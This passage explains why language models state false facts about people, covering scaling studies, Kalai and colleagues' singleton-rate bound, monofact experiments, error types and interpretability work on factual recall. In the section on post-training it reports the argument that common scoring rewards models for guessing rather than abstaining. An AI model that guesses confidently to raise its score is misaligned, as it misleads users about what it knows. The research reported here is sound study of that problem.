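$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

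Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the equation predicts a quality of 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the predictions rise to 0.81 and 0.35. Because the equation uses the logarithms of $P$ and $S$, each further gain requires multiplying the model's size or the number of works on the topic.

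Smith and colleagues call the curve's three parts the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. At the floor, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" for first authors in all 24 topics.

In the steep middle part of the curve, the quality of references rises quickly with both model size and coverage. Models here often name a real paper but get its year, journal or a co-author wrong. These errors most resemble a false detail in a biography, because the reference looks genuine and a search for the title finds a real work.

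Large models have little room to improve on well-covered topics because they already score near the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

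Within a topic, smaller models mostly recalled the best-known papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the larger model recalled more of the less famous papers.

Smith and colleagues propose interference as the explanation. In their account, a model stores more facts than it has room to keep apart, so the traces of different facts overlap. Repetition in training strengthens a fact's own trace, and a larger model has more room, which reduces interference. The results fit this account but don't prove it, because nobody varied how often a fact appeared in training while holding everything else fixed.

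The study covered only scholarly references, so its equation shouldn't be used to calculate the error rate of a biography. The models could also choose which papers to list, and probably chose the ones they recalled best, whereas a question about a particular footballer's career gives them no such choice. Size and coverage together explained about 60% of the variation in quality, so differences in training still matter a good deal. Smith co-founded the company whose service checked the references, but the other four authors handled the comparison with human reviewers. The reviewers agreed with the service on 94.4% of ratings, and the service never accepted a fake reference as real.

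The broad pattern also holds for people. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, found that ChatGPT was far more precise about widely mentioned people than about obscure ones.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review several reasons why models are more likely to get rare facts wrong. A fact that appears rarely in the training text causes few adjustments to the model's parameters, and later training on other text can partly undo them. A common continuation may also be the safer prediction for a rare fact, so a model can learn what is typical of footballers better than what is true of a particular one. An unusual name may split into many tokens, which can make it harder to learn as a unit. Some sampling settings also exclude unlikely tokens, so the correct word may be ruled out even if the model gives it some probability.

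Badhe and colleagues report that language models have weaker recall for people and events from regions with little text online, and for historical facts that modern pages seldom mention. A national champion from the 1950s may therefore appear rarely in the training data, even if every sports fan in the champion's country knows the name.

### Why facts seen once set a floor on errors

Kalai and colleagues prove a more exact result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has completed pretraining but not post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

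An informal argument explains this floor. In a large set of statements about birthdays, famous people may appear many times and others only once. If one statement is removed at random, the chance that no remaining statement is about the same person equals the share of statements whose subject appears only once. The removed statement can stand in for a user's next question, so the same share estimates how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing from the training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

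A base model imitates its training text, so if that text usually states people's birthdays, the model will too, even for a person whose birthday is missing from the text. Every date is then equally plausible, so the one it states will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

In principle, a model could memorise every birthday in its training data, so even when people appear there only once, it need not get their birthdays wrong. The number of people who appear once matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the data.

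Let $s$ be the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, and let $N$ be the number of statements. For birthdays, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The second term accounts for lucky guesses and other small effects, and the third accounts for chance in the selection of training statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It looks at the answers to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold, and is the gap between the probability the model gives them and how often they occur in the real distribution.

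The sampling term is large unless there is a lot of data. With 10,000 statements it is 0.90, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, but with 100 million it falls to about 0.015. A singleton rate of 20% then means an error rate of at least 18%, if $\delta$ is zero. This lower bound is close to the best error rate a calibrated model can achieve, because Kalai and colleagues describe a method that nearly reaches it.

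The proof assumes that:

- each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so that nothing else in the data helps to predict it;
- every training statement is true, and there is only one way to write each fact;
- the questions follow the same distribution as the training statements;
- the model is well calibrated, so that $\delta$ is small.

Birthdays fit the first assumption well, but birthplaces fit it less well because a Polish surname makes Warsaw more likely than Lima. The second assumption makes the result conservative, since false training statements would add errors. The third means the floor applies to a whole mix of questions, not to a single question such as Lewandowski's birthday, which the training data probably repeats many times.

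Kalai and colleagues defend the fourth assumption by pointing to how pretraining works. If a model systematically gave its likelier answers too much or too little probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so pretraining should remove most of this error. When tested on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

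*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the research, argues that pretraining makes errors unavoidable for one-off details but not for recurring regularities such as grammar.

Post-training can bring a model's error rate below the floor by teaching it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues write in the web article that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". A model that declined to answer every question about an unfamiliar birthday would no longer match the distribution of its training text, so $\delta$ would be large and the theorem would allow a low error rate. However, abstaining doesn't supply the missing date, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring methods reward guessing instead.

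### Experiments with facts seen once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested this relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They call a fact that appears exactly once a monofact.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. The training data contained 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements that the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. The smaller rise in false statements is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements that the theorem predicts.

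Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job and employer. When fewer of the facts were monofacts (facts that appear only once in the training data), the models learned faster and generated fewer false statements.

They also found that repetition could reduce errors without any new facts. In one test, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy at completing a particular person's details stayed about the same, although a model trained without the repetition continued to improve slightly.

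The effect depended on the type of model. For GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition late in training increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%.

Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model more likely to write about facts it has learned well. This would help more when the model can choose its own subject, as in their tests of free generation, than when a user asks for a particular person's birthday. The experiments support the link between one-off facts and errors, but they don't show that repetition would bring the same 40% reduction in chatbots that answer questions about athletes.

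### Three sources of error

An error doesn't always mean that the training data lacked the fact. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for the material behind false claims and sorted the errors into three types:

- Type A: the collection contained the correct fact, but the model still gave a false one.
- Type B: the collection contained the false claim, or a true statement that misleads when taken out of context.
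- Type C: the collection contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim.

An error can belong to both of the first two types, because the web often contains a fact and its denial.

In the case closest to a biography, Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 false claims for each of six models about where US senators had studied. For the Llama models, the text collection commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the correct college, which makes these Type A errors. One lookup will usually correct such an error. Finding out whether the model failed to store the fact or stored it but failed to recall it takes a different kind of test.

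The software package names that models invented often appeared in the text collection. For Llama 3 70B, 21 of 29 did. Some were real names of private files or of parts of other packages, which the model had used out of context. A model could make the same kind of mistake in a sports answer by calling Lewandowski's Club World Cup title a World Cup title.

Ravichander and colleagues also asked models about famous meetings between people whose lifetimes didn't overlap. When models described such a meeting, the two names rarely appeared together in any document, so the false story had little direct support in the training text. A search may find no explicit denial of an invented event like this, so the checker has to use other facts, such as birth and death dates.

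The method used by Ravichander and colleagues shows what text was available, but not what caused a particular error. Of the models whose errors they traced, only OLMo has public training data. For the Llama and GPT models, they searched public web collections that might resemble the real training data. They also searched for facts as the models had stated them, so they could have missed the same information worded differently.

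### What to check first

The following order is a judgment based on these results. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. Ranks, records and "firsts", such as "Poland's record goalscorer". They depend on other people's results, and often on the method of ranking and the date.
2. Totals and current facts, such as goals, number of titles or present club. A total is wrong if the model misses one event, and both kinds of claim go out of date.
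3. Titles and awards. Small models often invented them in Brzezinka's test. The competition's own list of winners usually settles the matter.
4. Exact dates and years, especially for events that few pages mention, such as a doctorate or a youth transfer.
5. Birthplaces, schools, early clubs and former employers. Many have a correct answer that is easy to find.
6. Nationality, sport, position and best-known club. For a famous athlete, thousands of pages repeat these facts.

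For a little-known person, dates and schools should move up the list, and even the facts in the last group need checking. A claim about a doping ban is worth checking before a goal total, even if the total is more likely to be wrong, because a false one could do more harm.

In the Lewandowski answer, a checker following this order would start with his scoring record and then his two FIFA awards, which are all correct. The Champions League and World Cup titles come next, so the checker would find that the World Cup title is false by the fourth of eight lookups.

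## How facts about a person are stored and read out

The way a model retrieves stored facts partly explains how it comes to write a false value next to true ones. Researchers have followed this process most closely for the simple question of which sport an athlete plays.

Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a good model completes with "basketball". Michael Jordan is the entity, playing a sport is the relation, and basketball is the attribute. Experiments on several models support this account:

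1. The first layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token, "Jordan".
2. Feed-forward layers add information about him to the vector at that token, including his sport.
3. Later attention layers carry the sport to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model calculates what comes next.

When the model processes "Jordan" in "Jordan plays the sport of", it can't yet use the words that follow, because a token's vector draws only on that token and earlier ones. It therefore adds many attributes of the person to the vector before it has any information about which one is needed.

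### Joining the parts of a name

"Michael" and "Jordan" are both common names, so neither alone identifies the basketball player. *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines how a model combines the two. The team used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, so their results describe successful recall.

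To find out when the model combines the tokens of a name, the team replaced the output of the attention layers from layer 2 onwards with an average, which removes anything specific to one athlete. They then read the sport from the vector at the last token of the name, and accuracy fell only slightly. Only attention moves information between tokens, so layers 0 and 1 must already have combined most of the name.

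For names of two tokens, these layers do something close to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. But a sum can't identify a person. Suppose the score for "basketball" were a number $f$ for the first name plus a number $g$ for the surname. Then

$$[f(\text{Michael}) + g(\text{Jordan})] + [f(\text{Tim}) + g(\text{Duncan})] = [f(\text{Michael}) + g(\text{Duncan})] + [f(\text{Tim}) + g(\text{Jordan})]$$

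Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If a model scores the answer "basketball" by adding a number for the first name to a number for the last name, and both players score above the threshold, then "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" must score above it too, whether or not that person played basketball. To avoid this, the model needs a step that responds to the combination of names. Feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so they can respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together without responding to either name alone.

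### Adding attributes at the end of the name

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues found evidence for this step with a method called causal tracing. They ran the same prompt three times, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all of its internal vectors.
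2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the entity's name, which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a single saved vector, at one token and one layer.

If putting the vector back makes "Seattle" more probable again, the vector carries information that the answer depends on. For a vector $h$ and a correct answer $a$, the effect is

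$$\text{effect}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(a) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a)$$

The researchers repeated this for every token and layer, using 1,000 facts and GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points, or nearly half. Restoring only what a feed-forward layer had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

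Meng and colleagues found stronger evidence for the feed-forward layers' role in a further test. When they restored a vector in one of the lowest layers but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that token as they were in the corrupted run, the restored vector lost its effect. This did not happen when they kept the attention outputs corrupted instead.

Causal tracing shows which vectors carry a fact during a run, but that isn't quite the same as showing which parameters store it. Meng and colleagues also edited facts by changing a middle feed-forward layer, but other researchers later edited facts in layers that tracing had not singled out. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model originally stored the fact.

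In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked at what the vector at the end of a name contains. They took the calculation that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores and applied it to vectors from earlier layers. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the highest-scoring tokens in the model GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

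They then compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each entity with Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens appeared in those paragraphs. When they cancelled what the early feed-forward layers had added, this share fell by about 88%. Cancelling the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

A token can be related to a person without being a fact about them. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the high-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A model that reads a city from a vector like this one could give "Bangkok" when the right answer is "Jakarta". Geva and colleagues didn't test whether related tokens lead to false answers, and their way of reading vectors is only approximate.

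Pythia retrieves an athlete's sport mainly in feed-forward layers 2 to 6. By layer 6, a simple classifier could identify the right sport from the model's activations at the end of the name for about 90% of the athletes. The classifier worked almost as well when the prompt contained only the name, so the model retrieves the sport even without a question about it.

### What *Fact Finding* could not decode

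Google DeepMind's team found where this lookup happens. They tested two explanations of how the five layers perform it, but say they mostly failed to work it out.

In the simpler explanation, some neurons (the individual units of a feed-forward layer) each recognise certain full names and add everything the model knows about those people. If so, the neurons that matter for one fact about Michael Jordan should also matter for his other facts. The team replaced each neuron's output with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on nine facts about him. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on the others. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. Disrupting the connections between the five layers also did clear damage, which shouldn't happen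 if every neuron works directly from the name.

Under the other explanation, early layers would turn each name into an arbitrary code, so that Michael Jordan's code has nothing in common with Michael Smith's, and later layers would look up the sport that belongs to the code. A classifier should then do no better than chance until the lookup begins, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, a difference related to the known-entity features that later studies describe. Coding and lookup may still happen in the same layers, because the name vectors became less like simple sums as they passed through them, but the team found this possibility very hard to prove or disprove.

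One neuron had a partly understandable role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and without it the model was worse at predicting "baseball" for those players. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

If different neurons support different facts about the same person, a model can have a footballer's birthplace firmly stored and his titles barely stored at all, so it can give the right birthplace and the wrong titles in one answer. If specialists can't decode how a fairly small model stores one fact about each of 1,500 athletes, developers can't yet inspect a model's parameters to see which titles it has stored for Lewandowski.

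### Carrying the sport to the answer

The name's vector contains many attributes, so the model still has to select the right one. To trace this step, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens by setting the score behind the attention weight to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 questions each, all of which the model had answered correctly. They blocked several neighbouring layers at once because the information might already have passed between the tokens in an earlier layer.

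Blocking the last token of the prompt from drawing on the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from drawing on the other words, such as "plays the sport of", lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation before information about the person, and can use the relation to select the attribute.

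Geva and colleagues also checked what attention adds at the last token. In GPT-2, for 68% of the questions, at least one attention layer added a vector whose highest-scoring token was the model's answer. When they blocked attention to the name, this happened for only 30%. In the name's own vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average, so attention doesn't just copy the most prominent attribute. The feed-forward layers at the last token added such a vector for 31% of the questions, sometimes after attention had already done so.

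Each attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different tokens. Google DeepMind's team traced much of the readout of an athlete's sport to one head in layer 16 of Pythia. They replaced everything from that layer onwards with a single linear calculation built from the head's parameters and the model's scores for the three sports. Accuracy on the selected athletes fell only from 100% to 98%, so reading out an athlete's sport is much simpler than looking it up.

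### How partial signals add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several parts of the model each contribute some evidence, and the answer comes from the total. This differs from the account so far, which suggests that the model finds one fact and outputs it.

Their method relies on the way transformers add each layer's output to the existing vector. The final score $z_a$ of a possible answer $a$ is therefore roughly a sum of contributions:

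$$z_a \approx \sum_c u_a \cdot v_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the vector that component $c$ (an attention head or a feed-forward layer) adds at the last token, and $u_a$ is the vector the model uses to score the answer $a$. The researchers also divided each head's contribution by the tokens from which it came. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads draw on the name and raise the scores of his attributes. Some raise "basketball" even when the prompt asks for his country.
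- Relation heads draw on "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the athlete is.
- Mixed heads draw on both, and favour the correct sport.
- Feed-forward layers at the last token also raise many sports, without favouring the right one.

None of these contributions has to determine the answer alone. "Basketball" scores highest because it is both an attribute of Michael Jordan and a sport, so every kind of contribution raises its score. The lower-scoring tokens show the separate contributions. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", Pythia's highest-scoring token was "football", but "golf", "baseball" and "hockey" were also in the top six, as was "quarterback", which is true of Brady but isn't a sport. For Alan Turing's university, "Manchester" came first, followed by "Cambridge" and "Edinburgh".

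This arrangement suggests how a false value could score highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an athlete plays tennis and that the relation raises the score for football by 3, basketball by 2 and tennis by 1. The athlete's name raises only the score for tennis, by 4 if the model has stored the fact well and by 1 if it has stored it badly. Tennis therefore totals 5 in the first case but only 2 in the second, which puts it below football's 3.

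| | Football | Basketball | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the relation | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total score, fact stored well | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Probability | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| Total score, fact stored badly | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 58% | 21% | 21% |

In the second case, the model still has some correct information, but a general bias towards popular sports outweighs it, so the model will most often write "football". The false World Cup title could arise in a similar way, if a bias towards famous trophies outweighs a weak signal for the titles the player did win.

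Chughtai and colleagues didn't test this explanation of errors, because they chose 106 prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They also didn't measure how much each kind of contribution matters, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary.

Their findings fit the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail on "B is A". Training on sentences that begin with Lewandowski's name can strengthen the path from his name to an attribute without creating a path from the attribute to his name. A model may therefore answer a question about him correctly but fail to name him when given the same facts.

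### From an entity to an attribute by a linear map

For some relations, the whole process from entity to attribute is close to one simple calculation. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated it with a linear map plus a constant:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

In this formula, $s$ is the vector at the last token of the entity's name, and $o$ is the vector from which the model calculates its answer. Each relation, such as "has the capital", has its own matrix $W$ and vector $b$, which are the same for every entity. The number $\beta$ increases the effect of differences between entities. The researchers found $W$ by measuring how small changes in $s$ alter $o$ for a few example entities and averaging the results.

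They judged the map by how often its first token matched the full model's, using examples that the model answered correctly. It worked well for most relations but not all. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers for that relation more than 6% of the time.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same contrast in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. A linear map reproduced the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They attribute much of the difference to what the entity's vector already contains. To test this, they measured how readily the model produced the answer after a neutral prompt, the entity's name followed by "is known for". The linear map tended to work better for relations where the answer came up more readily,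 with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

When asked to write freely about each entity, the model mentioned the correct sport for 69% of athletes, but the correct university for only 32% of people and the correct father for 11%. A name seems to bring up the sport almost automatically, while details of family and education seem to require more specific recall.

### Why false values are often of the right type

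A single map that works for every entity will also produce an output for an entity the model has never encountered. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give more false answers for relations where such a map works well.

They estimated the map by a different method, fitting it to known pairs of entities and attributes. For a relation $r$, it predicts the attribute's vector $\hat{o}$ from the entity's vector $s$:

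$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

They then measured how much closer the prediction came to the attribute's real vector $o$ than the entity's vector had been, using pairs that had played no part in the fitting:

$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}\,[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)]$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, so a high $\Delta\cos$ means a relation is close to linear.

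For the test, Lu and colleagues built a benchmark called SyntHal, which has 15 relations, including a person's sport, playing position, university and father, and 200 invented entities for each. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata raised doubts about only five of the 3,000 prompts. Since the entities don't exist, any specific answer is a hallucination, and the model should say it doesn't know.

Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave false answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations of .58 to .84 between $\Delta\cos$ and the rate of false answers. A landmark's country is a highly linear relation, and one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. A company's chief executive is a much less linear relation, and models declined such questions more often, though one made up a name for the head of "Dalete Systems".

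Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 false answers about real entities. About 81% were values of the right kind, such as a real country when the question asked for a country. This share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations between .75 and .82. For less linear relations, models more often invented a value, such as "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. Some of the "false" answers may have been correct, because the researchers accepted only one value per question.

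In the proposed explanation, a linear map leads to the region that contains the vectors for countries or sports, even when the model has no stored fact to select the right country or sport. This would help explain why a false birthplace is usually a real city and a false title is usually a real competition. It also fits the general push towards "some sport" that Chughtai and colleagues found.

However, the evidence is correlational, and each correlation is based on only 15 relations. Nobody changed how linear a relation was inside a model to see whether the rate of false answers changed. The number of possible answers could explain part of the result. There are only seven continents but a vast number of possible fathers, so a continent is easier both to guess and to fit with a linear map. Lu and colleagues tried six statistical controls for differences of this kind. The association stayed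 positive with all six, but it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for an estimate of the effective number of possible answers.

When models gave an answer about a real entity, they were more often right if the relation was linear, so linearity isn't a fault in itself. A relation may make a false value easy to produce, but instructions can keep a model from stating it. When Lu and colleagues told the models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know", most of them gave almost no false answers about the invented entities.

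### Why varied wording makes a fact retrievable

The experiments above examine finished models, whose training data is rarely known in full. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem with their invented biographies. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, they studied when a model can answer questions about facts it has memorised. They trained models on the biographies, taught them to answer questions about half the people, and then asked about the other half.

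When training included only one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text but answered few of the new questions correctly. It answered nearly all of them correctly when training included several biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order.

Varied texts do more than repeat the facts. In a single fixed text, the birthplace and university always come before the employer, so the model can learn to predict the employer from all the words before it. A question that gives only the name doesn't supply those words. If the wording and order vary, the name is the only dependable clue, so the model learns to connect each attribute directly to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by checking whether a simple classifier could read the attributes from the model's vector at the name. It could after varied training, but mostly not after training on a single text.

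Training on varied biographies of some people also improved recall of facts about others who had only one biography each, apparently because the model learned a general way of linking facts to names. This suggests that ten differently worded articles about an athlete's title win would improve recall of it more than ten copies of the same agency report, although nobody has tested that in a large chatbot.

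### When knowledge and hallucination appear

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used similar biographies to follow a model through training. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of residence. The researchers tested each fact in wording the model had not seen for that person, to distinguish knowledge from memorised sentences.

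They compared the model with an ideal predictor that knows how common each value is but nothing about any individual. The average prediction error (the loss) of such a predictor is

$$L_0 = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of people with the value $v$. If 100 birthplaces were equally common, it would give each a probability of 1%, and its loss would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

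Training went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned which values are common, and its loss fell to about $L_0$.
2. Its loss then stayed there for some time. This plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.
3. The model began to connect individual people with their attributes, and the loss fell further.

During the plateau, the model apparently learns to use the person's name when predicting an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at various points in its training and used them in a second model that was starting from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from the very beginning of training were worse than untrained ones, probably because the first model had by then learned to predict the right kind of value from words such as "is a native of", but had not yet learned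 to use the name to predict that person's value.

As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to hallucinate, making overconfident predictions about people who weren't in its training data. Before that, it could only spread its probability over the common values. A plausible explanation is that the path from names to attributes operates for any name, even one with no stored facts, but the result doesn't establish that cause.

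When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on new people, it quickly lost facts it had already learned. They trace this loss to the associations in the feed-forward layers.

They also varied how often each person appeared. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned facts about the rarest people more slowly. Training on famous athletes may therefore help a model learn to recall facts about athletes in general, but leave less training for little-known ones.

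### Which findings rest on small models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots, because researchers need full access to the parameters and often have to repeat a run thousands of times.

| Finding | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion |
| Selecting an attribute through attention | GPT-2 and GPT-J | 1.5 and 6 billion |
| Looking up an athlete's sport | Pythia | 2.8 billion |
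| Adding up partial signals | Mainly Pythia | 2.8 billion |
| Linear maps and what a name brings up | Mainly OLMo-3 | 7 billion |
| Linear relations and false answers | Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen | 7 to 8 billion |
| Stages of learning | A model trained only on biographies | 44 million |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in Smith and colleagues' test, has more than 500 times as many parameters as the Pythia model.

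Some results extend to other models. Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of attention head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between linearity and false answers in a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters.

Other details probably differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families and reports that in Qwen models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the feed-forward layers did. Chughtai and colleagues also found early evidence that relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models. If so, the boost these heads give to sports as answers may be better tailored to the particular athlete in larger models. The general order, from name to attributes to answer, is therefore better supported than claims about which layers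 or components carry out each step.

These experiments also required the model to answer immediately. A model that reasons first can write down related facts about an athlete, and its attention layers can then use that text when it names a title.

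## Testing whether a fact is missing or stored but not recalled

When a model names the wrong title for an athlete, it may never have stored the correct one in its parameters (an "empty shelf"), or it may have stored it but failed to produce it when asked (a "lost key"). Both errors look the same in the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to tell them apart. The paper calls storing a fact "encoding" and producing it in answer to a question "recall."

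### The test step by step

The test starts from a text that was probably in the training data. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia. Suppose an article about Lewandowski contains this sentence, which is constructed but true:

> On 22 September 2015, Lewandowski came on at half-time for Bayern Munich and scored five goals in nine minutes against VfL Wolfsburg.

To find out whether a model has stored the opponent:

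1. Give the model the article up to the word "against" and have it continue.
2. Give it the same text, but replace the unfinished sentence with a question about the opponent. A chatbot might otherwise continue the sentence sensibly without ever naming the club.
3. Ask the question without the article, once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday wording. This is the direct question.
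4. Ask the reverse question, "Which player scored five goals in nine minutes against Wolfsburg in 2015?", also in two wordings. Its answer is the name that came first in the article.
5. With thinking turned off, sample eight answers to each of these six prompts at temperature 1 and grade them.
6. Repeat the four questions from steps 3 and 4 with thinking turned on.

If $c$ answers to a prompt are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade is

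$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

Refusals and partly correct answers don't count either way. The model passes a prompt if $g$ is above 0.5.

A model counts as having encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two prompts that include the article, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four questions. Thinking is turned off for the encoding prompts because the model could otherwise infer the club from other facts.

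### Five profiles, applied to one match

Suppose a model gives these numbers of correct answers about the Wolfsburg match, and all its other answers are incorrect. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 7 of 8 | Not tested |
| Question after the article | 8 of 8 | Not tested |
| Direct question, close wording | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
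| Direct question, everyday wording | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Reverse question, close wording | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reverse question, everyday wording | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The model has encoded the fact. It doesn't know it without thinking, because it fails both reverse questions (four out of eight is only half). With thinking it passes all four questions, so the profile is "recall with thinking". Other results would give other profiles:

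| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | What would change in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | At least five correct answers to each reverse question without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | The reverse questions still fail with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | Both prompts with the article fail |
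| Encoding failure | No | No | No | Both prompts with the article fail, and so does a question with thinking |

In a sixth possible combination, a model answers questions about a fact correctly without thinking but hasn't encoded the fact. This occurred in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and Calderon and colleagues attribute it to chance or grading errors.

### What 13 models had stored

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact has the six prompts above and multiple-choice versions of the four questions. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, with and without thinking, and a language model graded about 4.5 million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the models. The remainder, at most 1% for each model, is inference without encoding.

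| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
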